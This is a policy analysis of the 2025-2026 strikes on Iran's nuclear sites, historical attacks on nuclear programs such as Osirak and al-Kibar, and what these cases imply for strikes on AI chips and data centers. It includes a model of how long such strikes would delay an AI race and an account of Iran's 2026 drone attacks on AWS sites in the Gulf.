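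A few trucks could carry the stockpile, even in heavy containers, because 440.9 kg of uranium weighs about 650 kg as uranium hexafluoride. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Iran could have been taking material out, bringing equipment in or repairing the entrance. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That is weaker evidence than his inspectors' earlier verification of 432.9 kg.

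In a memorandum of 17 June, Iran and the United States agreed that a final deal would address Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, including by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's November report, records that Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The agency still cannot give the stockpile's size, composition or location.

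### The loss of inspection

Inspections stopped when the bombing began, and the IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but in November Iran declared that agreement terminated.

Some inspections resumed, and by late February 2026 the agency had been at least once to every declared facility that the strikes had not hit, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. It had not visited any of the bombed ones. Iran argued that normal inspections were impossible while threats of attack continued, and Grossi replied that Iran could not make its legal duty depend on the threats ending. The new war then stopped inspections again, and inspectors have since visited only Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement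 with Iran* (2026), the UK government complained that Iran had given the agency no access to any nuclear facility between its June and September reports.

The agency aims to detect any diversion of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. By its November 2026 report, 17 months had passed since the strikes. The agency therefore could not conclude that Iran had kept its material in peaceful use, though it did not accuse Iran of diverting any.

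The bombing is only part of the reason inspectors lack information about Iran's nuclear program. They lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so they did not know how many spare machines Iran had when the strikes began. Albright and Faragasso listed centrifuges that Iran had made but not yet installed among the parts of the program that survived. In 2021, Iran also stopped applying a rule that required it to give the International Atomic Energy Agency design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility.

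That rule mattered for the enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the Israeli attack began that day and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to the Reuters story *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (CNA, 2026). In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks had hit the plant too, without saying whether it held any uranium. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it works. If it is in those tunnels and can run, Iran may have centrifuges near its largest store of uranium enriched to 60%.

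On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had identified no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) compared this with Gabbard's written testimony to Congress earlier that year that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability.

Grossi's statement is good evidence that the old plants are not enriching uranium on a large scale. Natanz would need new power equipment to run thousands of centrifuges, and much of that work would probably be visible from above. The statement is weaker evidence against enrichment with a few hundred centrifuges, which need much less power. It also covered only the damaged sites, and Davar's *יו"ר סבא"א* (2026) pointed out that Grossi had not mentioned Pickaxe Mountain or other places where Israel and the United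 States suspect Iran has moved its work. Satellites had also shown activity at Natanz and Fordow by February, and the IAEA could not determine its purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, from November 2025, described cleanup and fortification at the bombed sites, which would not necessarily count as repair.

### What the 2026 war hit

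Reports from November 2026 give different impressions of whether the new war damaged nuclear sites. CNA mentioned only the June 2025 campaign when explaining what wrecked Iran's enrichment plants. Hürriyet Daily News reported that nuclear facilities had also been hit in the latest war, and La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) said that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had all been struck again.

According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, the agency saw damage on 3 March to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. Iran reported more attacks on Natanz that month, and satellite pictures showed damage to other buildings there, none of them used for nuclear work. Iran also reported several attacks on the Bushehr site, where the agency saw damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. Iran said an attack on 27 March hit the Khondab plant, which makes heavy water, a material some reactors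 need. The plant was severely damaged, but the agency does not class it as a nuclear facility.

The agency listed no new attack on Fordow or the Isfahan tunnels, and its November account, as published by Tabnak, added none. *La Nouvelle Tribune*'s claim about Fordow and Isfahan therefore lacks the agency's support. Attackers hit nuclear sites in 2026, but outsiders have found no sign of another major attack on the enrichment halls or the stored uranium.

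The Jerusalem Post reported that the Institute found, from satellite pictures, that the attackers gave priority to sites where Iran might turn uranium into a weapon and did little new damage to enrichment sites. One target was Min Zadai, a site suspected of a key role in restoring Iran's ability to build weapons after June 2025.

Experts disagree about how much the strikes achieved. In May 2026 the Institute judged that they had ruined important facilities and killed people central to Iran's weaponization work, which Vilches Arguello (2026) described as a major setback in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Days earlier, Slattery and colleagues had reported that US intelligence still estimated Iran would need one year to build a bomb, the same estimate as in summer 2025.

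The two findings may be compatible, because an estimate of how soon Iran could build a weapon need not reflect how likely the weapon is to work. David Albright, who runs the Institute, told Reuters (2026) that the killing of scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He accepted that bombs cannot wipe out knowledge but thought that "know-how certainly can be destroyed," distinguishing what engineers can read in a document from what they learn by doing the work. Rubio and other officials also argued that damage to Iran's air defenses had reduced the threat, because Iran would find it harder to protect a rush to build a bomb. That damage would make a later attack easier, but it would not lengthen the time Iran needs to build a bomb.

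### Did the hardening work?

One reading of this record is that hardening failed. Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that Fordow was there to keep enrichment going if Natanz came under attack. Although Fordow is inside a mountain and Natanz is under a layer of earth, Fordow kept running for at most nine days after Natanz was attacked. As far as outsiders can tell, neither plant has produced anything since.

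The evidence that Fordow is shut is strong, but the evidence that bomb damage is keeping it shut is weaker. Iran had sealed the tunnels before the American bombs fell, and it may be leaving the plant shut because reopening it would invite another attack. Some of the centrifuges may even be intact. If so, Iran could recover more quickly once the threat went away, but Fordow's hardening would still have failed to keep the plant usable.

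Others conclude that the hardening protected what mattered. Most of the 60% enriched uranium probably survived, the largest share of it in tunnels so deep that the United States did not try to bomb through the rock. Iran also has spare centrifuges, an enrichment plant that inspectors cannot find, and a more ambitious complex at Pickaxe Mountain, which was not hit in either war.

The uranium stockpile is the best evidence that depth protects a site. CNN reported that Caine told senators in a classified briefing that the United States did not try to destroy the tunnels themselves because of their depth, and no one has produced evidence that the uranium inside was destroyed. Even so, Iran may have trouble using it. The strikes damaged the entrances, and satellites and spies are watching the few known ones for any attempt to take the material out.

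Pickaxe Mountain is much weaker evidence. Nobody has attacked it, because the attackers had other priorities, lacked a way in or did not think it urgent, so its survival does not show that the rock would have protected a working plant. A CSIS study of six years of satellite pictures, reported by Iran International in September 2026, suggested that the site might not yet be able to enrich uranium.

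Hardening did little to protect Iran's nuclear expertise. Iran put its centrifuges under a mountain, but its scientists lived and worked above ground, and the people and buildings that made centrifuge parts and uranium metal were above ground too. Israel could attack all of these without penetrating any rock. Much of the expertise must still have survived, because thousands of people had worked on the program for decades.

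Fordow and the Isfahan tunnels fared differently partly because of what Iran kept in them. Fordow's centrifuges spin continuously and need power, air and staff, so the site had openings and equipment outside the mountain. The Isfahan tunnels held containers of uranium hexafluoride, which need almost nothing for months at a time, so Iran could fill the entrances with earth and leave the material there. Isfahan was probably deeper too, and no one has tested how much that mattered.

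Pickaxe Mountain will have the same problem as Fordow if Iran installs cascades there. In July and August 2026, satellite images showed workers raising and hardening its tunnel entrances, which Iran cannot bury. They were also reinforcing the ground around the entrances and paving roads inside the site.

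## How long attacks delay a program

An attack on a weapons program can remove the stock it has already made, its capacity to make more, or its workers' know-how. The government then replaces what it lost, and some losses take far longer to replace than others. The attack may also lead the government to spend more on the program or abandon it.

If a program continues with the same effort after an attack, the delay is roughly the amount lost divided by the rate of replacement. Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium weighed about 650 kg as uranium hexafluoride. Fordow and the pilot plant at Natanz together made 185.8 kg of that material between early February and mid-May 2025. At that pace, Iran would have needed about eleven months to replace the stockpile.

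By Holdren's figures, making 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium from 5% enriched uranium takes about 15,000 separative work units (SWU). With 1% of its earlier capacity, Iran would need 15 to 25 years to do that work. The delay from losing both the stock and the capacity is therefore far longer than the sum of the delays from losing each alone.

Effort is harder to estimate, because it depends on what a government decides after an attack. The best-documented case is Iraq's.

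### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Reactors turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb in place of highly enriched uranium. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had run.

Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the Osiraq raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as many as 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argues that it caused no substantial delay. He first argues that the reactor could have made little plutonium. The table gives the estimates he collected and how long each implies the reactor would have taken to make 5 kg, the least that even a very sophisticated bomb needs.

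| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more pessimistic about the reactor than any of these, estimating that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

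Iraq would have had difficulty secretly making plutonium for a bomb at the Osirak reactor. French technicians worked there every day, and IAEA inspectors were to visit as often as every two weeks. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research requires, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries. Reiter concludes that the reactor Israel destroyed would probably never have given Iraq a bomb.

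The weak point in Reiter's argument is that it depends on the inspections lasting. Iraq had agreed to let French technicians inspect the site only until 1989, and in 1980 it kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months after an Iranian air raid. He replies that some of the French stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *Operation Opera Redux*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes a smaller, tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear center.

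Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. It stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught Iraq how to disguise and disperse its factories, and how to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected the thousand to be ready by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, estimated that the country could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

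In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter describes the reactor as part of a quest for a weapon and writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979. The account of that order comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several other people with knowledge of the program accuse of exaggerating or lying. Saddam did say publicly in 1975 that buying the reactor was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief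 for International Security, allows for such ambitions and argues that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how, which it could have used later if it got a more suitable reactor that nobody inspected.

The size of the setback depends on whether Iraq had a weapons program in 1981, which is disputed. If it had none, the raid delayed nothing and instead helped to start one. If it had one, the raid removed its main facility, and the length of the delay depends on how soon Iraq would otherwise have got around the inspectors.

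### Why some delay may have been enough

Kenneth Pollack, a former official on the US National Security Council, accepts that the raid only set Iraq back. He argues that the delay was enough because it kept Saddam from having a bomb during his war with Iran or the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections ended the program. Tamsett adds that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, where it could not solve its supply, scientific and engineering problems in time.

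Reiter answers that even without the raid, Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991. Its scientists had not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress the core or the part that starts the chain reaction, and a plutonium bomb would have needed both too. This is a good reply to the claim that the raid alone kept Saddam from having a bomb in 1991. It is less convincing as proof that the raid caused no delay, because a country that already has plutonium may work harder on the rest of the weapon.

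Pollack's argument also relies heavily on luck. Israel did not know in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and bring about the war that let inspectors dismantle his program. The bombing in that war did not destroy the whole program. Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many bombs missed and that some plants survived partly because the United States did not know about them.

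Still, any delay gives time for other events to intervene, and so does waiting instead of attacking. *The Begin Doctrine*, a study of the raids on Iraq and Syria from the Israeli think tank INSS, lists among the reasons not to attack that a hostile regime may fall or that other powers may stop its program, as they did with Libya's.

The date when Iraq might have had a bomb is also a poor measure of the setback, which is the difference between that date and the date Iraq would have had one without the raid. Albright's estimate of 1995 is 14 years after the raid, close to Barak's figure of 15. But Iraq could have taken until after 1995 without the raid, if inspectors had kept Osirak from making plutonium and Iraq had not started a secret program until later.

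### Al-Kibar and the wider record

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build at al-Kibar. The reactor had not started operating. Few governments condemned the attack. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about the site, and is not known to have started building another reactor.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in a policy brief that the outcomes in Syria and Iraq differed because the effect of an attack depends on how far the program has got. A country with very little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find a foreign supplier. One partway to producing its own bomb material might give up or try harder. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have a stake in doing so.

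Syria fits the first description. Fuhrmann points out that Syria and Iraq each had a single main facility, so Israel had to destroy only one target in each country. But civil war began in Syria in 2011, so it is impossible to know whether the government would have tried again. The raid alone can explain the lack of a new program for only about four years.

The wartime attacks on heavy water in Norway show the difference between stock and capacity more clearly. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant that produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear program, but set production back by only a few months. When Germany tried to move the heavy water and related equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

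Too few nuclear programs have been attacked to support a general rule about how long attacks delay them. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear program (Norway, Osirak and al-Kibar), because she leaves out those that were part of the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War.

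Fuhrmann and his fellow political scientist Sarah Kreps studied the record more systematically in *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), which examined whether bombing nuclear facilities affects the spread of nuclear weapons. Their findings were mixed, according to the passage that Carpenter and Grufman (2011) quote in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*.

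In a companion study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that attacks are more likely when the attacker thinks the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise act aggressively. The governments that get attacked may therefore be unusually determined, so if one continues its program afterward, it is hard to tell whether the attack was the reason or it would have continued anyway.

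### How Iran responded

Iran has given a different answer to each attack. After Stuxnet it replaced the broken centrifuges and went on adding machines.

In April 2021, five days after the attack on Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. This brought it closer to a bomb with the centrifuges it still had, whereas rebuilding the damaged cascades would only have restored what it had before. The attacks had destroyed machines and workshops, but a few years later Iran had a larger program and a much more dangerous stockpile.

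The sabotage was not the only cause of that growth. Iran had already been abandoning the 2015 deal, and it might have moved to 60% enrichment anyway to put pressure on Washington. The timing makes the attack the most likely trigger for the move to 60%, but not necessarily the cause of the whole program's growth.

Davenport reports that after the June 2025 strikes, members of Iran's parliament drafted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but parliament instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Under that law, Iran can cooperate again only after it receives assurances that its nuclear sites and scientists will be safe and that others will respect its right to enrich uranium.

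In her 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacking a country as advanced as Iran could speed up its acquisition of a bomb. By November 2026, outsiders had found no evidence that this had happened. She also warned that attacks push programs out of sight, and that warning has held up better. Iran's response since 2025 is consistent with its government either being deterred or working where outsiders can't see.

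### Making up for lost chips

The same reasoning applies to AI computing power, often called compute, but rapid growth can shorten the delay. A country that adds more chips each year than it had in total the year before can replace heavy losses by continuing at the same rate.

Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year, and an attack destroys half of it. The attack immediately sets the country back to where it was a year earlier. But if the chip factories keep to their schedule, they will deliver as much computing power in the next twelve months as the country had before the attack. The country regains its old level in about seven months. After a year it has 1.5 times its old level instead of the planned 2, which puts it five months behind schedule.

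If the level before the attack is 1 and the attack destroys a share L, the country has 2^t − L after t years. The table also shows what happens if the attack permanently halves chip factory output.

| Chips destroyed | Chip production | Time to regain the old level | Behind schedule after 1 year | Behind schedule after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Unchanged | 7 months | 5 months | 1 month |
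| 90% | Unchanged | 11 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| Half | Halved | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 90% | Halved | 18 months | 21 months | 14 months |

If production continues, losing 90% of a country's chips hardly matters after three years. If the attack also halves production, the country stays at least a year behind as long as deliveries keep growing. The example is crude, since real chips wear out and growth could slow, but it shows why an attacker would care more about factories than data centers. Installed chips would matter more if growth were slower. With no growth in yearly deliveries, for example, a country that had built up its stock over five years would need four and a half years to replace 90% of it.

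### A model of strikes on computing power

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long attacks on computing power would delay the United States or China in building superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost everything.

The model starts with a target, the amount of effective computing power that such a system would need. Effective computing power increases with better methods as well as more chips. If developers find a way to train an equally good AI model with half the calculations, their effective computing power doubles with the same chips.

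The next part of the model combines a forecast of how many AI chips the world will have with data from the research group Epoch AI on who owns them and how they are spread across clusters. China's share falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the strikes, assuming the United States has partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. Another part, taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly researchers find better methods, given that they need chips for experiments. The author then removed chips from the forecast and measured how much later each country reached the target.

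| Strikes | What they destroy | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centers | 50–90% of existing chips, once | Very little delay |
| Chip factories | Most future production | Longest delay nearly ten times greater, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both together | Existing chips and future production | Longest delay not much greater, but the strikes stay effective for longer |
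| Continuing strikes | 90% of existing chips, then 90% of new ones every month, as well as factories | Greatest delay |

Factories matter so much because fewer than a dozen plants make or package the most advanced AI chips. Packaging joins each processor to its memory. Destroying those plants would probably eliminate more than 90% of new computing power for years, according to the model's author.

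Attacking chip factories works best early, before most of the chips a developer will need have been made. But by the time there is convincing evidence that AI is becoming dangerously powerful, the developer may already have installed enough chips. Barak similarly worried about attacking Fordow too late.

### Pooling what is left

A government can also respond to an attack by seizing the surviving chips and giving them to its best developer. In the model, that developer gets 90% of those chips and of any built afterwards, and uses them all for research instead of serving customers.

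Giving one developer most of the computing power that survives an attack can more than make up for its losses. Suppose the leading developer has a quarter of the country's computing power, and an attack destroys half of the country's total. If the government then gives that developer 90% of what remains, the developer has 45% of the original total, almost twice what it had before. The attack would have to destroy more than 72% of the country's computing power to leave the developer with less than it started with.

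In the model, pooling nearly cancels the delay from a single attack on both data centers and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack. Similarly, Saddam put far more money and people into Iraq's nuclear program after losing the Osirak reactor.

But pooling the surviving chips would be harder than the model's arithmetic implies. They would be in different buildings, owned by different companies. Without fast connections between the buildings, the chips would be more useful for many separate experiments than for one big training run. A government would also have to be willing to take computing power away from businesses and the public during a crisis.

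### One to five years

In the model, the estimated delay from physical attacks is roughly one to five years. In scenarios where the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay never exceeds three years. These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet, above all that computing power will keep growing quickly and that AI will soon speed up its own development.

The model also assumes that the defender keeps racing and pays whatever it costs to rebuild on schedule. The author acknowledges that an attack would probably scare off private investors and their insurers, and that it is unclear whether a government would replace that funding. After their reactors were bombed, Iraq spent much more on its nuclear program, while Syria apparently did not restart its own. If investors stopped paying for data centers, the delay could be longer than the model predicts.

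Other assumptions favor the attacker. The model assumes that an attack destroys a given share of the chips, although the author expects that an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some with separate strikes on several buildings. It counts only the loss of chips, so it leaves out the effects on the people, power supplies and stored models that a developer depends on.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers what would happen if two leading AI powers agreed to pause development. Chips would keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could advance faster than before. In the paper's calculation, a country six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. A strike that interrupted training but left the chip factories alone would have the same weakness, because the developer would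 restart with more chips than it had when it stopped.

### Who makes the replacements

Countries recover slowly from losing something that only a foreign supplier can provide. Iraq could not replace its Osirak reactor after France refused to rebuild it, and Syria had relied on North Korea for its reactor. Iran could replace its IR-1 centrifuges quickly because it made them itself.

The United States designs most of the leading AI chips but depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them. If an attack destroyed an American data center, the owner could replace it as long as new chips kept arriving, much as Iran could refill a broken cascade at Natanz with new centrifuges. Losing a TSMC plant would be more like Iraq's loss of the Osirak reactor, except that the United States has much more money and expertise with which to build a substitute.

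China has its own chip manufacturer, SMIC, but it also relies heavily on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes, some of which it gets through smugglers. A Chinese attack on TSMC would reduce China's own supply as well. The United States could slow China's growth more cheaply by tightening export controls, which cut off future chips without destroying anything.

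## Data centers struck in the 2026 Gulf war

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three commercial data centers in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The sites belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computers and storage. The strikes provided some evidence on how much computing power an attack would destroy and how quickly the owner could recover. Estimates of how long an attack would delay an AI developer depend on both.

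### Two days in March

Accounts of the attacks differ on when they happened and what hit the Bahrain site. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a London defense institute, dates all three attacks to the morning of Sunday 1 March and says debris damaged the Bahrain site. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted it. AWS (2026) reported a different sequence in the notices it posted on its status page as the sites failed.

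| Site | Local time | Cause, according to AWS |
|---|---|---|
| First UAE site | 1 March, about 4:30 p.m. | Direct hit |
| Bahrain site | 2 March, about 9 a.m. | Drone that struck close by |
| Second UAE site | 2 March, about 10 a.m. | Direct hit |

The times for 2 March are those of AWS's first notice of trouble, so the drones may have struck somewhat earlier. AWS at first wrote only that "objects" had struck the first building and did not mention drones until a day and a half later. Debris could well have caused the damage in Bahrain, and nothing AWS published supports a direct hit there in March.

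### How the backups failed

At the first UAE site, the impact caused sparks and a fire. Firefighters shut off the power supply and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. At some of the sites, the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Natanz also lost its main and backup power together in June 2025, but there Israel had to destroy both.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones," each with its own data centers. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over, so losing one building should not have caused much disruption. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that the zones are physically separate but no more than 100 kilometers apart, with very fast connections between them.

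AWS's main storage service is built to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it kept running normally when the first UAE zone failed on 1 March. When a second zone failed the next morning, customers began getting frequent errors when storing or fetching data. They could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged third zone. The website they used to manage their systems also broke, just as many of them needed to move those systems elsewhere.

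Engineers design backups this way because accidents seldom coincide. If each of three zones failed on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more would be down on the same day about once in nine years. An enemy can make failures coincide by striking several zones, and in the UAE the failures came less than 18 hours apart.

Bahrain, the nearest alternative region, also had problems, and AWS reported the first of them three minutes before those at the second UAE site. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a software company's log of the outage, records that its engineers tried to move their service to Bahrain on 2 March but found that essential AWS services there were not responding. They restored a limited version that evening.

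Banking apps, company systems and financial technology platforms went down across the region, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) adds that government bodies also relied on the impaired services. The UAE normally has strict rules about keeping companies' data in the country, but it let some organizations move theirs abroad. The effects outside the Gulf were small. AP contrasted them with earlier AWS software faults, which had caused worldwide outages.

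### From hours to months

AWS's expectations for recovery got steadily worse.

| Date of notice | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | Not yet damaged |
| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
| 15 September | No date; data held only in one zone lost | No date; data held only in Bahrain lost |

After damage disabled one zone of AWS's Bahrain region, AWS urged customers to leave the region, and companies that had built their own products on AWS gave similar advice. *Prisma Access : AWS Bahrain Deployments* (2026), a 26 March notice from the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommended moving to Europe or India. In April a second zone failed and the whole region became unavailable. Most customers had left by then. AWS tried to recover the remaining customers' data, but announced in September that it had no options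 left.

In the UAE, AWS could not recover data that customers had kept only in the first zone hit. By September, AWS also counted the third UAE zone as affected, although that zone had kept working in March. AWS did not explain what had happened there.

The Wall Street Journal counted more than 130 AWS services still disrupted in the UAE in September and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each. On AWS's list, the five are services it runs worldwide, such as its content delivery network. In mid-November, AWS still listed the services specific to the two regions as disrupted, though it had said in April some customers' systems in the UAE were working normally.

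AWS has not published how many servers it lost, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay is due to damage. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written early in the war, called the damage moderate, while the Wall Street Journal inferred from the length of the outage that it was severe. Amazon may also have seen little point in installing new equipment where drones could strike again. Fordow is also still shut, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that is due to damage and how much to the risk of another strike.

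### Tehran, the target lists and later attacks

RUSI calls the March strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, meaning data centers that rent computing to outside customers. That may well be right, but attacks on other kinds of data centers began earlier. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had targeted the Ukrainian government's data center with a cruise missile early in its invasion.

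On 11 March a strike also hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards and the army. CSIS reports that the strike disrupted salary payments to Iranian forces and, citing The Jerusalem Post, that online banking stopped working at least temporarily. CSIS does not name the attacker, but both the United States and Israel were bombing Iran at the time.

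The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. They belonged to IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle. In late March the Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, including the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

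G42 leads the construction of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which is planned to draw 5 gigawatts of power and is to include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as Stargate's core partners, which means Iran had threatened at least three of the companies involved.

On 21 July the Guards said they had attacked Amazon's data center in Bahrain in response to American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the claim in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). AWS's September notice mentions damage in Bahrain only in March and April. The July attack may have missed, hit a site already out of service, or never taken place.

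In June 2025 Iran could not respond in kind to the attack on its nuclear plants. A year later, with this unconfirmed claim, the Guards were presenting an American-owned data center within easy reach of Iran as the target to hit in return for an attack on a nuclear site.

The threats continued in October, when the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. Bahrain's military was still intercepting Iranian attacks on 18 November, according to JNS's *Bahrain, Kuwait report aerial attacks, issue security warnings* (2026).

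At the end of November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centers in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he told CNN, according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that he predicted a crisis worse than the one that began in 1929.

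About half a dozen analysts consulted by CNN disagreed, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian summary of CNN's analysis. They thought broad, sustained attacks could seriously hurt the economies of the six Gulf states, which have around 115 data centers, but would not paralyze global networks or crash the American economy.

### Why Iran attacked

The Guards told Iranian state media that they wanted to find out what part the data centers played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. They also said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the US military.

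RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether the sites did any military work. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where they run each customer's work, and they can move that work between buildings. RUSI thinks Iran more likely wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies whose shares drive the US stock market, use up air defense missiles and disrupt daily life. Rezaei's threat, which was openly about the American economy, supports that reading.

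None of these motives involves slowing a rival's AI research, so the attacks are a poor test of MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. They do remove one possible obstacle to it, which is that governments might hesitate to bomb a commercial data center.

### Air defense, insurance and investment

AP notes that the guards, fences and cameras at data centers are there to stop intruders, not missiles. The owners depend on the host country for air defense. By September Iran had fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, according to the Wall Street Journal, far more than at Israel. Even effective air defenses will probably let a few through under that much fire.

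The UAE is considering interceptors near its data centers, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction, according to a Reuters report cited by BolNews. It may also spread the planned Abu Dhabi campus across the country. Dispersal limits the damage from any one hit, but Iran hit two of AWS's UAE zones even though they were in separate places. Dispersal also suits cloud services better than training, which works best with the chips close together.

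Insurance has become much more expensive, EnterpriseAM reports. CSIS suggests that Washington could act as a backup insurer if companies' policies do not cover acts of war. It also wants the government to share intelligence with companies faster and to declare a policy of treating attacks on critical American firms as attacks on the United States. That policy might do more in peacetime, but it probably would not have protected the AWS sites, because the United States was already bombing Iran when the drones struck.

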